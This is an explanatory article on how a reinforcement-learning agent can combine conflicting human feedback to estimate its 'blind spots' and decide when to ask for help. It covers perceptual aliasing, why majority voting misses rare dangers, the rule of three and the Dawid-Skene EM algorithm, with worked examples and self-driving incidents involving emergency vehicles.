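# How an agent can use conflicting human feedback to estimate its errors and decide when to ask for help

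## What is a blind spot, and why do people's labels for one situation conflict?

An AI agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions, such as the software that drives a car. Developers often train an agent in a simulator before letting it act in the world, because practice there costs little and a crash hurts nobody. But no simulator copies the world completely, so a trained agent can have faults it can't detect. People can help find these faults by watching the agent work and marking its actions as acceptable or unacceptable, or by doing the job themselves while the agent compares its choices with theirs. Their marks often conflict. They may mark an action acceptable one time and unacceptable the next, in situations that look the same to the agent.

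Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Microsoft Research worked out how an agent can use such contradictions to estimate where it is likely to make mistakes, so that it can ask a person for help there and act alone elsewhere. They called the places where it makes mistakes *blind spots*. The work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

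### The ambulance and the large white car

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive, turn and stop in a simulator without ambulances or fire engines. When the car meets an ambulance on a real road, it confidently drives on when it should pull over. A longer journal version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), adds that the car cannot tell the ambulance from a large white car.

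The driving software is the agent. Its *policy* is the rule that gives an action in each situation, and a *situation* is what the agent perceives at one moment, here a large white vehicle close by. Behind that one situation lie two *underlying states* of the world. Either the vehicle is a family car and driving on is right, or it is an ambulance and driving on is wrong. A person sitting in the car can see which. That person is the *oracle*, the source of feedback, and each piece of feedback is a *label*: 0 if the agent's action was acceptable, 1 if it was not. (The papers themselves speak of a "simulator state" or an "agent observation" where this account has "situation", and of "perceptual aliasing" when several states look alike.)

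The oracle can be any observer, human or machine, that perceives what the agent misses. The researchers suggest using a second machine with different sensors. For example, lidar measures three-dimensional shape with laser light but cannot detect colour, while a camera detects colour but not three-dimensional shape. In their experiments, the oracle was a program with access to the true state of a video game. Tests with real people were still future work in 2020.

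### A worst-case definition

Write $o$ for a situation, $s$ for an underlying state and $\pi(o)$ for the action that the policy gives in $o$. The oracle's judgement is a function $A(s,a)$, which equals 0 if action $a$ is acceptable in state $s$ and 1 if it is not. Then $o$ is a blind spot, written $B(o)=1$, if

$$\exists\, s \text{ behind } o \ \text{ such that } \ A(s,\pi(o)) = 1.$$

In words: there exists at least one underlying state, among those that could produce this situation, in which the agent's action is unacceptable. (The equation in the papers omits "behind $o$"; the sentence under it supplies the condition.)

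A situation is a blind spot if the policy's action is wrong in even one of the states behind it, however rare that state is. Suppose that the car meets a large white vehicle 1,000 times, and that the policy acts correctly for the 999 that are family cars but wrongly for the other one. Averaging over the encounters gives an error rate of 0.1%. This average is $\sum_s P(s \mid o)\,A(s,\pi(o))$, where $P(s \mid o)$ is the chance that state $s$ is the one behind the situation. The definition above gives 1 instead, because $B(o)$ is the maximum of $A(s,\pi(o))$ over the same states.

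The reason to use the maximum is that some mistakes are catastrophic, so the search has to give priority to rare dangers, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued in 2018. A thousand uneventful encounters do not make up for one ambulance that arrives late. An average also depends on where the car drives. Ambulances make up a larger share of white vehicles near a hospital than in a suburb, so the error rate would change with the route even though a dangerous state would exist either way.

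One drawback of this definition is that it does not rank blind spots by how often they conceal a danger. A situation that conceals one once in a million encounters counts as a blind spot, and so does a situation that conceals one every other time. The agent therefore learns the probability that a situation *is a blind spot*, which can be far higher than the probability that its next action there will be wrong. For example, an agent could be 99% sure that "large white vehicle close by" is a blind spot even though driving on is the right thing to do in 999 encounters out of 1,000.

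Blind spots also depend on the function $A$. In the experiments, the researchers calculated how much expected reward each action would lose compared with the best available action, and counted the action as unacceptable if the loss reached a cut-off, which they varied. A *strict* oracle accepts only the best action, while a *lenient* one rejects only actions that lose a lot of expected reward, which leaves fewer blind spots to find. A car that habitually stops a little past the line might have a blind spot under the strict standard but not under the lenient one.

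Driverless cars do get into trouble with ambulances on public roads. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a notice that the US road-safety regulator issued in July 2026, describes a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews: cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights and flares. That resembles the 2018 example closely, but the notice gives no cause, and the regulator did not identify specific incidents, as Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) pointed out. A car can block an ambulance for other reasons than failing to recognise it. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* covers a car of the robotaxi company Waymo that briefly stood in an ambulance's way in Austin, Texas; according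 to Waymo, the car was already making a U-turn to clear the road. (The head of the local ambulance service believed that the delay had no effect on patients.)

A crash on 8 May 2026 fits the definition better. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision, according to AutoSpies' account of Waymo's filing in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. An intersection with a hidden officer looked much the same as one with no officer, but the right actions were opposite. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the resulting recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, according to The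 Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Why predict the error instead of retraining the policy?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that changing the policy in response to an unacceptable label cannot fix blind spots of this kind. A policy takes the situation as its input, so it must treat two underlying states the same way if they produce the same situation. The right action is to drive at the speed limit if the vehicle is a family car, but to pull over and stop if it is an ambulance, so every possible policy is wrong in at least one of the two states. A car that learned to pull over from feedback about the ambulance would then pull over for every large white car on the road. No amount of further practice in the simulator would change this. Choosing at random would not help either, since a car that pulls over half the time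 is wrong half the time in both states.

This argument holds only if no action is acceptable in both states. If the agent could acceptably slow down and keep to the side for both an ambulance and an ordinary white car, one policy would work for both, and retraining would be the simpler fix. Such overlaps are more likely when the oracle is lenient. The ambulance example is persuasive because coming to a complete stop for every white car is itself dangerous.

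A lasting fix would give the agent the feature it lacks. An engineer who knows what is missing can add it, but people may not know before deployment, and nobody can specify the agent's representation of the world in advance if the agent learns it through a neural network. The researchers therefore propose finding the blind spots first, then refining the representation and the policy. Until then, the only option that suits both underlying states is to ask a person, who sees what the vehicle is and supplies the right action. Asking takes time and attention, so the agent needs to know in which situations to ask.

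A blind spot is harder to repair when the agent cannot sense the missing feature than when it has learned to ignore it. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, an account for general readers from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes a car without the sensors to tell an ambulance from a white car, and feedback cannot supply them. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, a follow-up study by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), starts from a milder fault, in which the agent can perceive the relevant features but has learned to ignore them because they made no difference in the simulator. By watching which features a person's actions depend on, the agent can recover the ones it ignored and distinguish states that had looked alike. The Waymo crash seems closer to this milder kind, since the car had seen the officer a moment earlier.

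The agent cannot perceive what distinguishes an ambulance from other vehicles, but it still has to recognise situations where one might be present. The researchers therefore assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent can perceive, such as a vehicle's size or colour. A warning about one large white vehicle then carries over to similar situations for which the agent has no labels. Without such a correlation, the labels would be useless outside the situations in which people gave them. Ordinary outlier detection does not solve this problem, because it flags cases that appear unusual, and the ambulance looks ordinary to this agent.

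### Where the contradictions come from

The oracle judges an action in an underlying state $s$, but the agent cannot perceive $s$ and records the label under the situation it observes, $o$. If the car passes nine family cars and one ambulance without pulling over, the agent records nine 0s for the family cars and a single 1 for the ambulance, all under the same situation. Ramya Ramakrishnan, quoted by MIT CSAIL, says the system notes that "it did something wrong, but it doesn't know why". The researchers call this *state representation noise*. "Noise" is a slightly odd word for it, since all ten labels are true and conflict only because the agent groups them together.

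State representation noise makes blind spots look safer than they are. Ordinary states are usually far more common than dangerous ones, so most blind spots receive mostly acceptable labels. If the oracle correctly judges the agent's own action, a single unacceptable label proves that a bad underlying state exists, which is all that the definition of a blind spot requires. An acceptable label shows only that the underlying state was harmless on that occasion. The agent can treat a longer run of acceptable labels as stronger evidence against a blind spot, but no run proves that the situation is safe, because the next white vehicle may be the ambulance.

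A different fault enters when nobody judges the agent's action directly. Suppose that the person drives and the software works out, moment by moment, what it would have done. Behind a slow lorry the person changes lanes, where the software would have braked. Both are sensible. The software knows only that the two actions differ, so it records an unacceptable label against itself. This is *action mismatch noise*, and it misleads towards danger. Safe situations pick up unacceptable labels that they do not deserve, and an agent that believed all of them would ask for help constantly. The neat proof from the last paragraph also fails, because an unacceptable label may now mean no more than a difference in driving style. (A match is better evidence. If the person acted well and the agent would have done the same, the agent's action was acceptable in that underlying state.)

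A mismatch is a good sign of error when the oracle is strict, because almost any departure from the best action is then unacceptable. But a lenient oracle accepts many different actions, so many mismatches are false alarms.

People also make mistakes. They can mark a safe situation as dangerous by grabbing the wheel needlessly, or mark a dangerous one as acceptable by failing to notice the danger. In the 2019 study, Ramakrishnan and colleagues allowed for the possibility that when a person's action differs from the agent's, the person is wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car asked a remote assistant whether it was facing a school bus with active signals, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the US transport accident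 investigators. Even when a person judges correctly, a slow reaction can put the label on the wrong action. A supervisor who takes the wheel a second late may label as unacceptable whatever the car was doing by then, and the agent has to work out which earlier action the person meant.

Finally, two competent people may disagree about what is acceptable because one is stricter than the other. Their labels can conflict even when both can see that the vehicle is an ambulance, and then there may be no single correct label to recover. In the 2018 experiments, the oracle was a program that applied one standard without error, so there were no slips or disagreements. The method had to handle only state representation noise and action mismatch noise.

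### Five ways of collecting labels

The 2018 study compared five types of feedback. They differ in who or what selects the states, and in whether the oracle judges the agent's action or the agent only compares actions.

| Feedback type | How a label arises | State representation noise | Action mismatch noise | Sampling bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | The agent acts and the oracle interrupts unacceptable actions; silence counts as approval | Yes | No | Yes, towards states that the agent reaches under supervision |
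| Demonstrations with action mismatch | The oracle acts; the agent records every difference from its own choice as unacceptable | Yes | Yes | Yes, towards states that the oracle reaches |
| Demonstrations with review | As above, but the oracle then judges the agent's choice wherever the two differed | Yes | No | Yes, towards states that the oracle reaches |
| Random states with action mismatch | A random draw picks the state; the agent compares its choice with the oracle's | Yes | Yes | No |
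| Random states with judgement | A random draw picks the state; the oracle judges the agent's choice | Yes | No | No |

State representation noise appears in every row, since no way of collecting labels gives the agent the missing feature. The random types are unrealistic, as the researchers say, because nobody gives feedback at randomly chosen moments of a drive, but they serve as baselines. For example, random states with judgement and demonstrations with review differ only in which states come up, so a gap in performance between them measures the harm from biased sampling.

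To give corrections in a real car, a person would sit in the driver's seat, let the car drive and take the wheel when it errs. Corrections are the most informative of the realistic types of feedback because each label concerns what the agent actually did, but they require constant attention. Inattention is dangerous because the agent counts a distracted supervisor's failure to intervene as approval. Demonstrations take less effort because people drive as they normally would.

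The sampling bias arises because each moment in a drive depends on the moments before it. Standard machine-learning methods assume that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, preferably the one the agent will meet later. A good driver who hears a siren pulls over early, so a recording of that drive never shows an ambulance right behind a car that has failed to move, which is the situation the agent's own policy would lead to. The same pattern appears in one of the group's test games, where the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit and cannot tell good fruit from bad. Demonstrations produced labels for positions far from bad fruit, because a skilled player keeps away from it, while corrections produced labels for positions closer in. Ramakrishnan and colleagues noted in 2020 that corrections also provide no labels for the worst places, because the oracle steers the agent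 away before it reaches them.

### Precision, recall and F1

The agent has to learn a *blind-spot model* from a limited number of labels. The model consists of a classifier that gives each situation a probability of being a blind spot, and a threshold above which the agent treats the situation as one. Accuracy is a poor way to score such a model. If 20 of 1,000 situations are blind spots, a model that classifies every situation as safe is 98% accurate but finds none of them.

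The researchers therefore use a score made up of two others. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, and *recall* is the share of true blind spots that the model finds. Say that a model raises 30 alarms in the 1,000 situations and that 15 of them are right. Its precision is 15/30, or 0.5, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

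which here comes to 0.6. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two components, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything, which would give perfect recall and a precision of 0.02.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. For an agent that asks for help at each alarm, this amounts to treating a needless question as being as bad as a missed danger, and few people would agree with that when an ambulance is on the road. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that where errors are worse than questions, a developer can choose a threshold that makes the agent avoid more errors but ask more often.

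## Why can a majority vote call a dangerous situation safe?

The simplest way to combine conflicting labels is to count them and keep the more common one. For the car that passed nine family cars and one ambulance without pulling over, there are nine acceptable labels and one unacceptable, so a majority vote marks "large white vehicle close by" as safe. MIT CSAIL uses the same nine-in-ten split to explain why counting is not enough. Ramakrishnan says there that unacceptable actions are so much rarer than acceptable ones that "the system will eventually learn to predict all situations as safe". In the group's game experiments, majority voting mostly predicted "safe".

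Majority voting is the most common way to combine labels in machine learning, and it often works well. It fails here because the labels lack the properties that voting relies on.

### What a majority vote assumes

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. A jury must choose between two verdicts, one of them correct. Each juror is right with the same probability $p$, and the jurors' errors are independent. For an odd number of jurors $n$, the majority is right with probability

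$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is greater than one half, this probability rises with $n$ and approaches 1. Jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct verdict 78% of the time in groups of three and 92% in groups of eleven. But if $p$ is less than one half, a larger jury does worse. Eleven jurors who are each right 30% of the time reach the correct verdict only 8% of the time.

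A majority vote treats the labels as independent, noisy readings of one truth, each more likely to be right than wrong. State representation noise breaks this assumption. Ten labels for "large white vehicle close by" are true reports about ten different vehicles. Similarly, if ten people each check a different room of a house for a gas leak and one of them smells gas, the other nine reports don't make the house safe.

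A majority vote treats each label as a vote on whether the situation is a blind spot, and most of these votes can be wrong. Let $r$ be the probability that a label for a blind spot is "unacceptable". If one large white vehicle in ten is an ambulance, $r$ is 0.1, and nine labels in ten count as votes that the situation is safe, even though each label is correct for the vehicle that the oracle saw.

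An average over all situations hides this. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 situations are blind spots with $r = 0.1$, and that labels for the other 980 are right 95% of the time. Then $0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.10$, or about 93%, of all labels are right, even though 90% of the labels for blind spots are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who are usually right can still be mostly wrong about a particular type of case, such as trials in which witnesses seem honest but lie. For a jury to be reliable for every defendant, its members must do better than chance both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The labels here do better than chance only when the situation is safe.

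### More labels make the wrong verdict more certain

Take a blind spot with $r = 0.1$ and ten labels. A strict majority of unacceptable labels means six or more, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.00015,$$

or 0.015%. The chance of at least one unacceptable label is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. In about two cases out of three, then, the agent has a record of the danger and the vote discards it.

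Collecting more labels makes this worse. The table gives the chance that a majority vote flags a situation as a blind spot, and the chance that a rule requiring only one unacceptable label does. The last column assumes that 5% of the labels for a safe situation are false alarms.

| Labels | Blind spot, majority vote | Blind spot, one-label rule | Safe situation, one-label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
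| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.015% | 65% | 40% |
| 30 | below 0.000001% | 96% | 79% |
| 100 | practically 0% | over 99.9% | 99% |

With enough labels, a majority vote would classify all 980 safe situations correctly but get all 20 blind spots wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the evidence available to a group limits its accuracy, even if the group is huge.

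A majority vote correctly shows whether the agent's action is *usually* acceptable. But it reliably detects a danger only if the danger is present in more than half of the encounters, and a developer would probably notice such a frequent fault without statistics.

The share of situations that are blind spots, $\alpha$, is separate from $r$, which measures how often the danger shows up within a blind spot. In this example, $\alpha$ is 2%. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that with enough labels, majority voting recovers every class, however rare, provided that the labellers are competent enough on each class separately. For instance, if some labellers recognise a rare defect 80% of the time and the others always miss it, more than 62.5% of the labellers must belong to the competent group for the vote to recover the defect, because $0.625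 \times 0.8$ is one half. Given enough labels, majority voting can therefore cope with a small $\alpha$, but no number of labels will overcome a small $r$.

### Is one unacceptable label enough?

The opposite rule flags a situation as soon as it receives one "unacceptable" label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply this rule to feedback in which the oracle judges the agent's own action. If the oracle makes no mistakes, every flag is correct.

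The rule can still need many labels. When $r = 0.1$, it misses 35% of blind spots after ten labels and needs 29 labels to find 95% of them. In the earlier example, where the car met one ambulance among 1,000 large white vehicles, a 95% chance of finding the blind spot requires about 3,000 labels.

False alarms, whether from action mismatch noise or a supervisor's mistake, do more damage. If 5% of the labels for safe situations are false alarms, the chance that a safe situation gets through ten labels without one is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. The one-label rule flags the other 40%. After 100 labels it flags nearly everything, because a flag is permanent and each new label is another chance to raise one. More labels therefore make both rules worse, since the majority vote misses more dangerous situations and the one-label rule flags more safe ones.

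In the earlier example of 1,000 situations with ten labels each, the one-label rule finds 13 of the 20 blind spots and raises about 393 false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.03 and an F1 score of 0.06. The majority vote almost certainly finds none of the blind spots, but its accuracy is 98%, compared with 60% for the one-label rule.

A cut-off between the two rules can do better. With 100 labels per situation, a developer could flag those with eight or more unacceptable labels. That would flag 79% of the blind spots with $r = 0.1$ and only 13% of the safe situations. But the developer can choose eight only because this example gives the two rates, 10% and 5%. If $r$ were 0.02, blind spots would receive fewer unacceptable labels on average than safe situations, and no minimum count would separate them reliably. In practice, neither rate is known at the outset, so the agent has to estimate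 both from the conflicting labels.

### How little a clean record proves

Many situations will have no unacceptable labels, but that does not prove they are safe. Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has not yet gone wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a simple check, which they credit to the statistician Hanley. If an event has not happened in $n$ cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$, as long as $n$ is more than 30.

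The number 3 comes from a short calculation. If the agent's action is unacceptable with probability $q$ in each encounter, the chance of $n$ acceptable labels in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest error rate that the clean record does not make implausible:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An agent needs about 300 acceptable labels for a single situation to bound its error rate there below 1%, and about 3,000 to bound it below one in 1,000. With only ten acceptable labels, the exact upper limit is 26%, so there could still be an ambulance in about one of every four encounters.

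O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, notes that this "rule of three" also requires independent trials with a constant probability. Driving data can violate both conditions. A car that spends a minute beside one white van may collect dozens of acceptable labels, but it has had only one encounter. And 300 encounters in a quiet suburb do not bound the error rate near a hospital. Even 300 independent encounters in the right place would only put an upper limit on the error rate, and a blind spot with a rate of one in 10,000 could fall below that limit.

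*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics article, warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate may backfire when a later decision depends on that estimate. An agent that assumed a 26% error rate wherever it had ten clean labels would ask for help almost everywhere, and its requests would not show the person answering them which situations were risky. The article recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means using all available information about how likely the event was beforehand and keeping the full range of uncertainty. For the agent, much of that information comes from the labels for *other* situations, which indicate how common blind spots are.

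### When is a majority vote good enough?

Most research on combining labels comes from crowdsourcing, where many people label the same picture or sentence. Because everyone sees the same item, there is normally one correct label, and each person's label is a noisy estimate of it. Under these conditions, it is hard to do much better than majority voting. The usual alternative is Dawid-Skene, a 1979 method that estimates the true classes and each labeller's error rates together.

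*SQUARE* (Sheshadri and Lease, 2013), an early benchmark for such methods, compared them on real crowd labels with known answers. On seven datasets with two classes, majority voting averaged 79.2% accuracy and Dawid-Skene 82.2%. On two of the tasks (judging whether one sentence implies another and which of two events came first), most workers were accurate and the more complex methods brought little or no improvement. The gap widened when the researchers replaced the workers' labels with simulated ones of lower quality. With workers who were right 65% of the time on average, majority voting reached 67% and Dawid-Skene 85%. At 55%, both fell to about 45%, so the more complex method did not help when the labels contained almost no information.

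Newer comparisons have found similar results. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) tested methods that estimate each labeller's ability and each item's difficulty, as examiners do for pupils and questions. These methods came first on four of six datasets, but by small margins, and the best method varied by dataset. Majority voting was 99% accurate on simple images with about 51 labels each, but only 81% accurate on pictures of animals that resemble other species, with about five labels each. On the animal pictures, methods that model which classes people confuse did clearly better.

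Better labels also modestly improve the classifier that learns from them. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), which used simulated votes, one type of classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points higher (on a scale of 100) with Dawid-Skene labels than with majority labels. But *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which combines the labels of eleven language models, uses a majority vote, partly because earlier studies found that it beat more complex methods with 10 to 20 fairly accurate labellers. Methods that estimate many error rates can also fit chance patterns in the votes instead of real ones.

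Majority voting suffers most when labellers differ in quality, because it gives the worst labeller as much weight as the best. *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise* (Zhao, 2026), a lecture at Brandeis University, illustrates this with a tiny simulation of 80 items and four labellers. As the worst labeller's accuracy fell from 70% to 10%, the accuracy of majority voting fell from 80% to 64%, while that of Dawid-Skene fell only from 81% to 76%.

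In the simplest case, all labellers have the same error rate, and that rate is the same for both classes. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, proved that a majority vote is then as accurate as any rule could be if and only if the rarer class makes up a larger share of the items than the error rate. With balanced classes, any error rate below 50% meets this condition. But if 2% of situations are blind spots, the labels have to be wrong less than 2% of the time. On a balanced set of 500 texts that workers had labelled as positive or negative, majority voting and a rule that used the workers' measured error rates were both 94.2% accurate. On a set with a 78 to 22 split, majority voting was 74.0% accurate and the other rule 78.4%.

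This result doesn't apply to blind spots with $r = 0.1$, because it assumes labels that are better than chance on both classes. It also treats a missed ambulance and a needless alarm as equally bad. Researchers need a different measure when the rare class matters most. Singer and colleagues, some of whom work for the French railway company SNCF, were concerned with inspections, where a vote can be highly accurate overall and still miss critical defects. Their method estimates each labeller's ability on each class separately, so it can distinguish a person who is good at recognising sound items from one who is good at recognising defects. Across 33 real datasets, it found a larger share of the rare class than the four methods they compared it with.

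Majority voting can still help an agent judge a single encounter. Suppose three people review the same recording of the car passing a white vehicle, all three can see what the vehicle is, and each wrongly objects to a safe action 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority wrongly objects only 0.7% of the time. Applying the one-label rule to ten such majority verdicts would flag 7% of safe situations instead of 40%, but would require three times as many labels. Voting works here because all three reviewers are judging the same vehicle. The ten encounters involve different vehicles, so nine approvals should not outvote a single well-founded objection.

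## How are conflicting labels turned into an error probability?

The agent has to estimate how often blind spots and safe situations are each labeled unacceptable. It could count these rates if it knew which situations were blind spots, but it needs the rates to work out which situations probably are. Ramakrishnan and colleagues handled this with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which starts with a rough guess about which situations are blind spots, estimates the rates from that guess, uses the rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

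### A method for patient records

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating errors in patient records. Clinicians who question the same patient may record different answers, and often nobody can check later who was right. The method can still estimate each clinician's error rates because, over many patients, a careless clinician's answers agree with everyone else's less often than a careful one's do.

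The estimates for one clinician form a *confusion matrix*, with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded answer. Each cell holds the chance of that answer given that true class. Zhao gives an example with three people who judge whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. An expert who is right 92% of the time answers "positive". The other two answer "negative", but one overuses that answer and the other answers at random. The expert says "positive" 23 times as often about positive sentences as about negative ones, so Dawid-Skene gives "positive" a probability of 93% despite the two "negative" answers.

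The original method fits one matrix per observer. The blind-spot work fits a single matrix for all labels:

| | Acceptable label | Unacceptable label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe situation | $1-f$ | $f$ |
| Blind spot | $1-r$ | $r$ |

The three numbers to estimate are $\alpha$, the share of situations that are blind spots; $r$, the chance that a label for a blind spot is unacceptable, as before; and $f$, the chance that a label for a safe situation is a false alarm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose Dawid-Skene partly because it has few numbers to estimate and works on sparse data.

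The matrix also has a different meaning, because a clinician's error rate reflects the clinician's accuracy, while $r$ depends mostly on how common the danger is. Even a flawless oracle produces a low $r$ where the danger is rare. One shared matrix was enough for the experiments because they had only one oracle. With several human supervisors, it would give a careless person's labels the same weight as a careful person's.

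### The algorithm step by step

Suppose there are $N$ situations. Situation $i$ has $n_i$ labels, of which $k_i$ are "unacceptable", and $p_i$ is the current estimate of the probability that the situation is a blind spot.

1. **Start.** Set $p_i = k_i/n_i$, the share of unacceptable labels.

2. **M step.** Treat the $p_i$ as correct and compute the three numbers:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i p_i k_i}{\sum_i p_i n_i}, \qquad f = \frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,k_i}{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,n_i}.$$

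These are ordinary proportions, except that a situation with $p_i = 0.3$ counts as 0.3 of a blind spot and 0.7 of a safe situation.

3. **E step.** Treat $\alpha$, $r$ and $f$ as correct and recompute each probability by Bayes' rule:

$$p_i = \frac{\alpha\, r^{k_i}(1-r)^{n_i-k_i}}{\alpha\, r^{k_i}(1-r)^{n_i-k_i} + (1-\alpha)\, f^{k_i}(1-f)^{n_i-k_i}}.$$

The numerator measures how well "blind spot" explains the labels, and the second term of the denominator measures how well "safe" explains them.

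4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure". According to Zhao, it typically takes 5 to 20 rounds, with most of the progress in the first two or three.

In a small example dataset, ten situations have ten labels each. Six situations have no unacceptable labels, two have one each, one has three and one has four.

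| Unacceptable labels out of ten | Situations | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 3% | 4% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 30% | 52% | 84% | 99% |
| 4 | 1 | 40% | 86% | 98% | over 99% |

The first M step gives $\alpha = 0.09$, $r = 0.30$ and $f = 0.07$. At those rates, a blind spot explains three or four unacceptable labels much better than false alarms do, so the probability of a blind spot rises for the two situations with that many. This lowers the estimate of $f$, which makes false alarms an even less likely explanation. The estimates converge to about $\alpha = 0.24$, $r = 0.31$ and $f = 0.02$. Ten situations are far too few for trustworthy estimates, but the result already differs clearly from a majority vote, which would label all ten acceptable because none has more than four unacceptable labels.

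The agent can use the labels to find two groups of situations with different rates of unacceptable labels, but the labels alone don't show which group contains the blind spots. Which group the agent treats as blind spots depends on its starting guess, which gives a higher probability to situations with more unacceptable labels. This is reasonable unless $f$ is higher than $r$, in which case the agent would identify the two groups the wrong way round.

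When the oracle judges the agent's own action and makes no mistakes, safe situations never receive unacceptable labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore use a constrained version of the algorithm for corrections and the other feedback types without action mismatch noise. They fix the "safe" row of the matrix at 100% acceptable, so $f = 0$ and only $\alpha$ and $r$ need to be estimated. They use the full algorithm for feedback that only compares actions.

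### If every objection is true

Suppose that the constrained version has settled on $\alpha = 0.2$ and $r = 0.1$, and that a situation has ten acceptable labels and no others. Then

$$P(\text{blind spot}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.2 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.08.$$

To do the same calculation with counts, suppose that 200 of 1,000 situations are blind spots and 800 are safe. After ten labels each, all 800 safe situations and about 70 of the blind spots have no objections. Blind spots are therefore 70 of the 870 situations without objections, or 8%. After thirty labels, only about 8 blind spots still have no objections, so the probability that a situation without objections is a blind spot falls to 1%.

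A single unacceptable label raises the probability of a blind spot to 100%, however many acceptable labels the situation has, because no safe situation could have produced it. The constrained version therefore flags everything that the one-label rule flags. It also gives a graded estimate for situations with only acceptable labels, which the one-label rule treats alike. Three acceptable labels leave a 15% chance of a blind spot, so the agent can identify that situation as needing more checking than one with thirty.

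### If some objections are false alarms

Now suppose the agent only compares its actions with a person's, so safe situations receive the label "unacceptable" 5% of the time. Let $r$ be 0.3 and keep $\alpha$ at 0.2. With ten labels per situation, Bayes' rule gives the following.

| Unacceptable labels out of ten | Probability of a blind spot | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | safe |
| 1 | 9% | safe |
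| 2 | 44% | safe |
| 3 | 86% | safe |
| 4 | 98% | safe |

Changing one label from acceptable to unacceptable multiplies the odds of a blind spot by $\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.7}$, or about 8, so the probability rises steeply as the number of unacceptable labels goes from one to three.

One objection in ten labels lowers the probability that the situation is a blind spot from 20%, before any labels, to 9%. Ten labels would include three objections on average if the situation were a blind spot and half an objection if it were safe, so one objection is closer to the average for a safe situation.

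The result also depends on $\alpha$. If only 2% of situations were blind spots, two objections in ten would give a 6% probability of a blind spot instead of 44%, and three would give 34% instead of 86%. An error in estimating $\alpha$ therefore affects every other probability.

### The chance that the next action is wrong

All these percentages are the chance that a situation *is a blind spot*. The chance that the agent's next action there is wrong is that percentage multiplied by the chance that the danger is present at that moment, which is $r$ if every objection is true. After ten acceptable labels, the situation has an 8% chance of being a blind spot, and the next action has a $0.08 \times 0.1$, or 0.8%, chance of being wrong. After one unacceptable label, these chances are 100% and 10%.

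With action mismatch noise, the product is only an upper limit, because some of the objections in a blind spot are false alarms and the danger is present less often than the rate $r$. With the rates above, two objections in ten give a 44% chance of a blind spot and at most a 13% chance that the next action is wrong.

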